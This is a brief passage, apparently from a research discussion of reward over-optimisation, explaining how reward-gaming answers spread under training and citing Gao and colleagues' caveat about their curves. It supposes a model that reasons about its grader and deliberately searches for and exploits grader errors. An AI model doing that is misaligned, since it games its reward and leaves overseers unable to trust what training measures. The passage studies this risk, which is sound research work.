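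Reward-seeking could change how gaming answers spread during over-optimisation. Under the tilt, a gaming answer's share depends on its reference probability and its reward, and in training the policy has to produce such an answer before the reward can reinforce it. A model that reasons about its grader might instead look for new errors in the grader and exploit one at the first opportunity. Gao and colleagues expected their models to be too weak for such strategies, and warned that their curves may no longer hold once models are capable of them.
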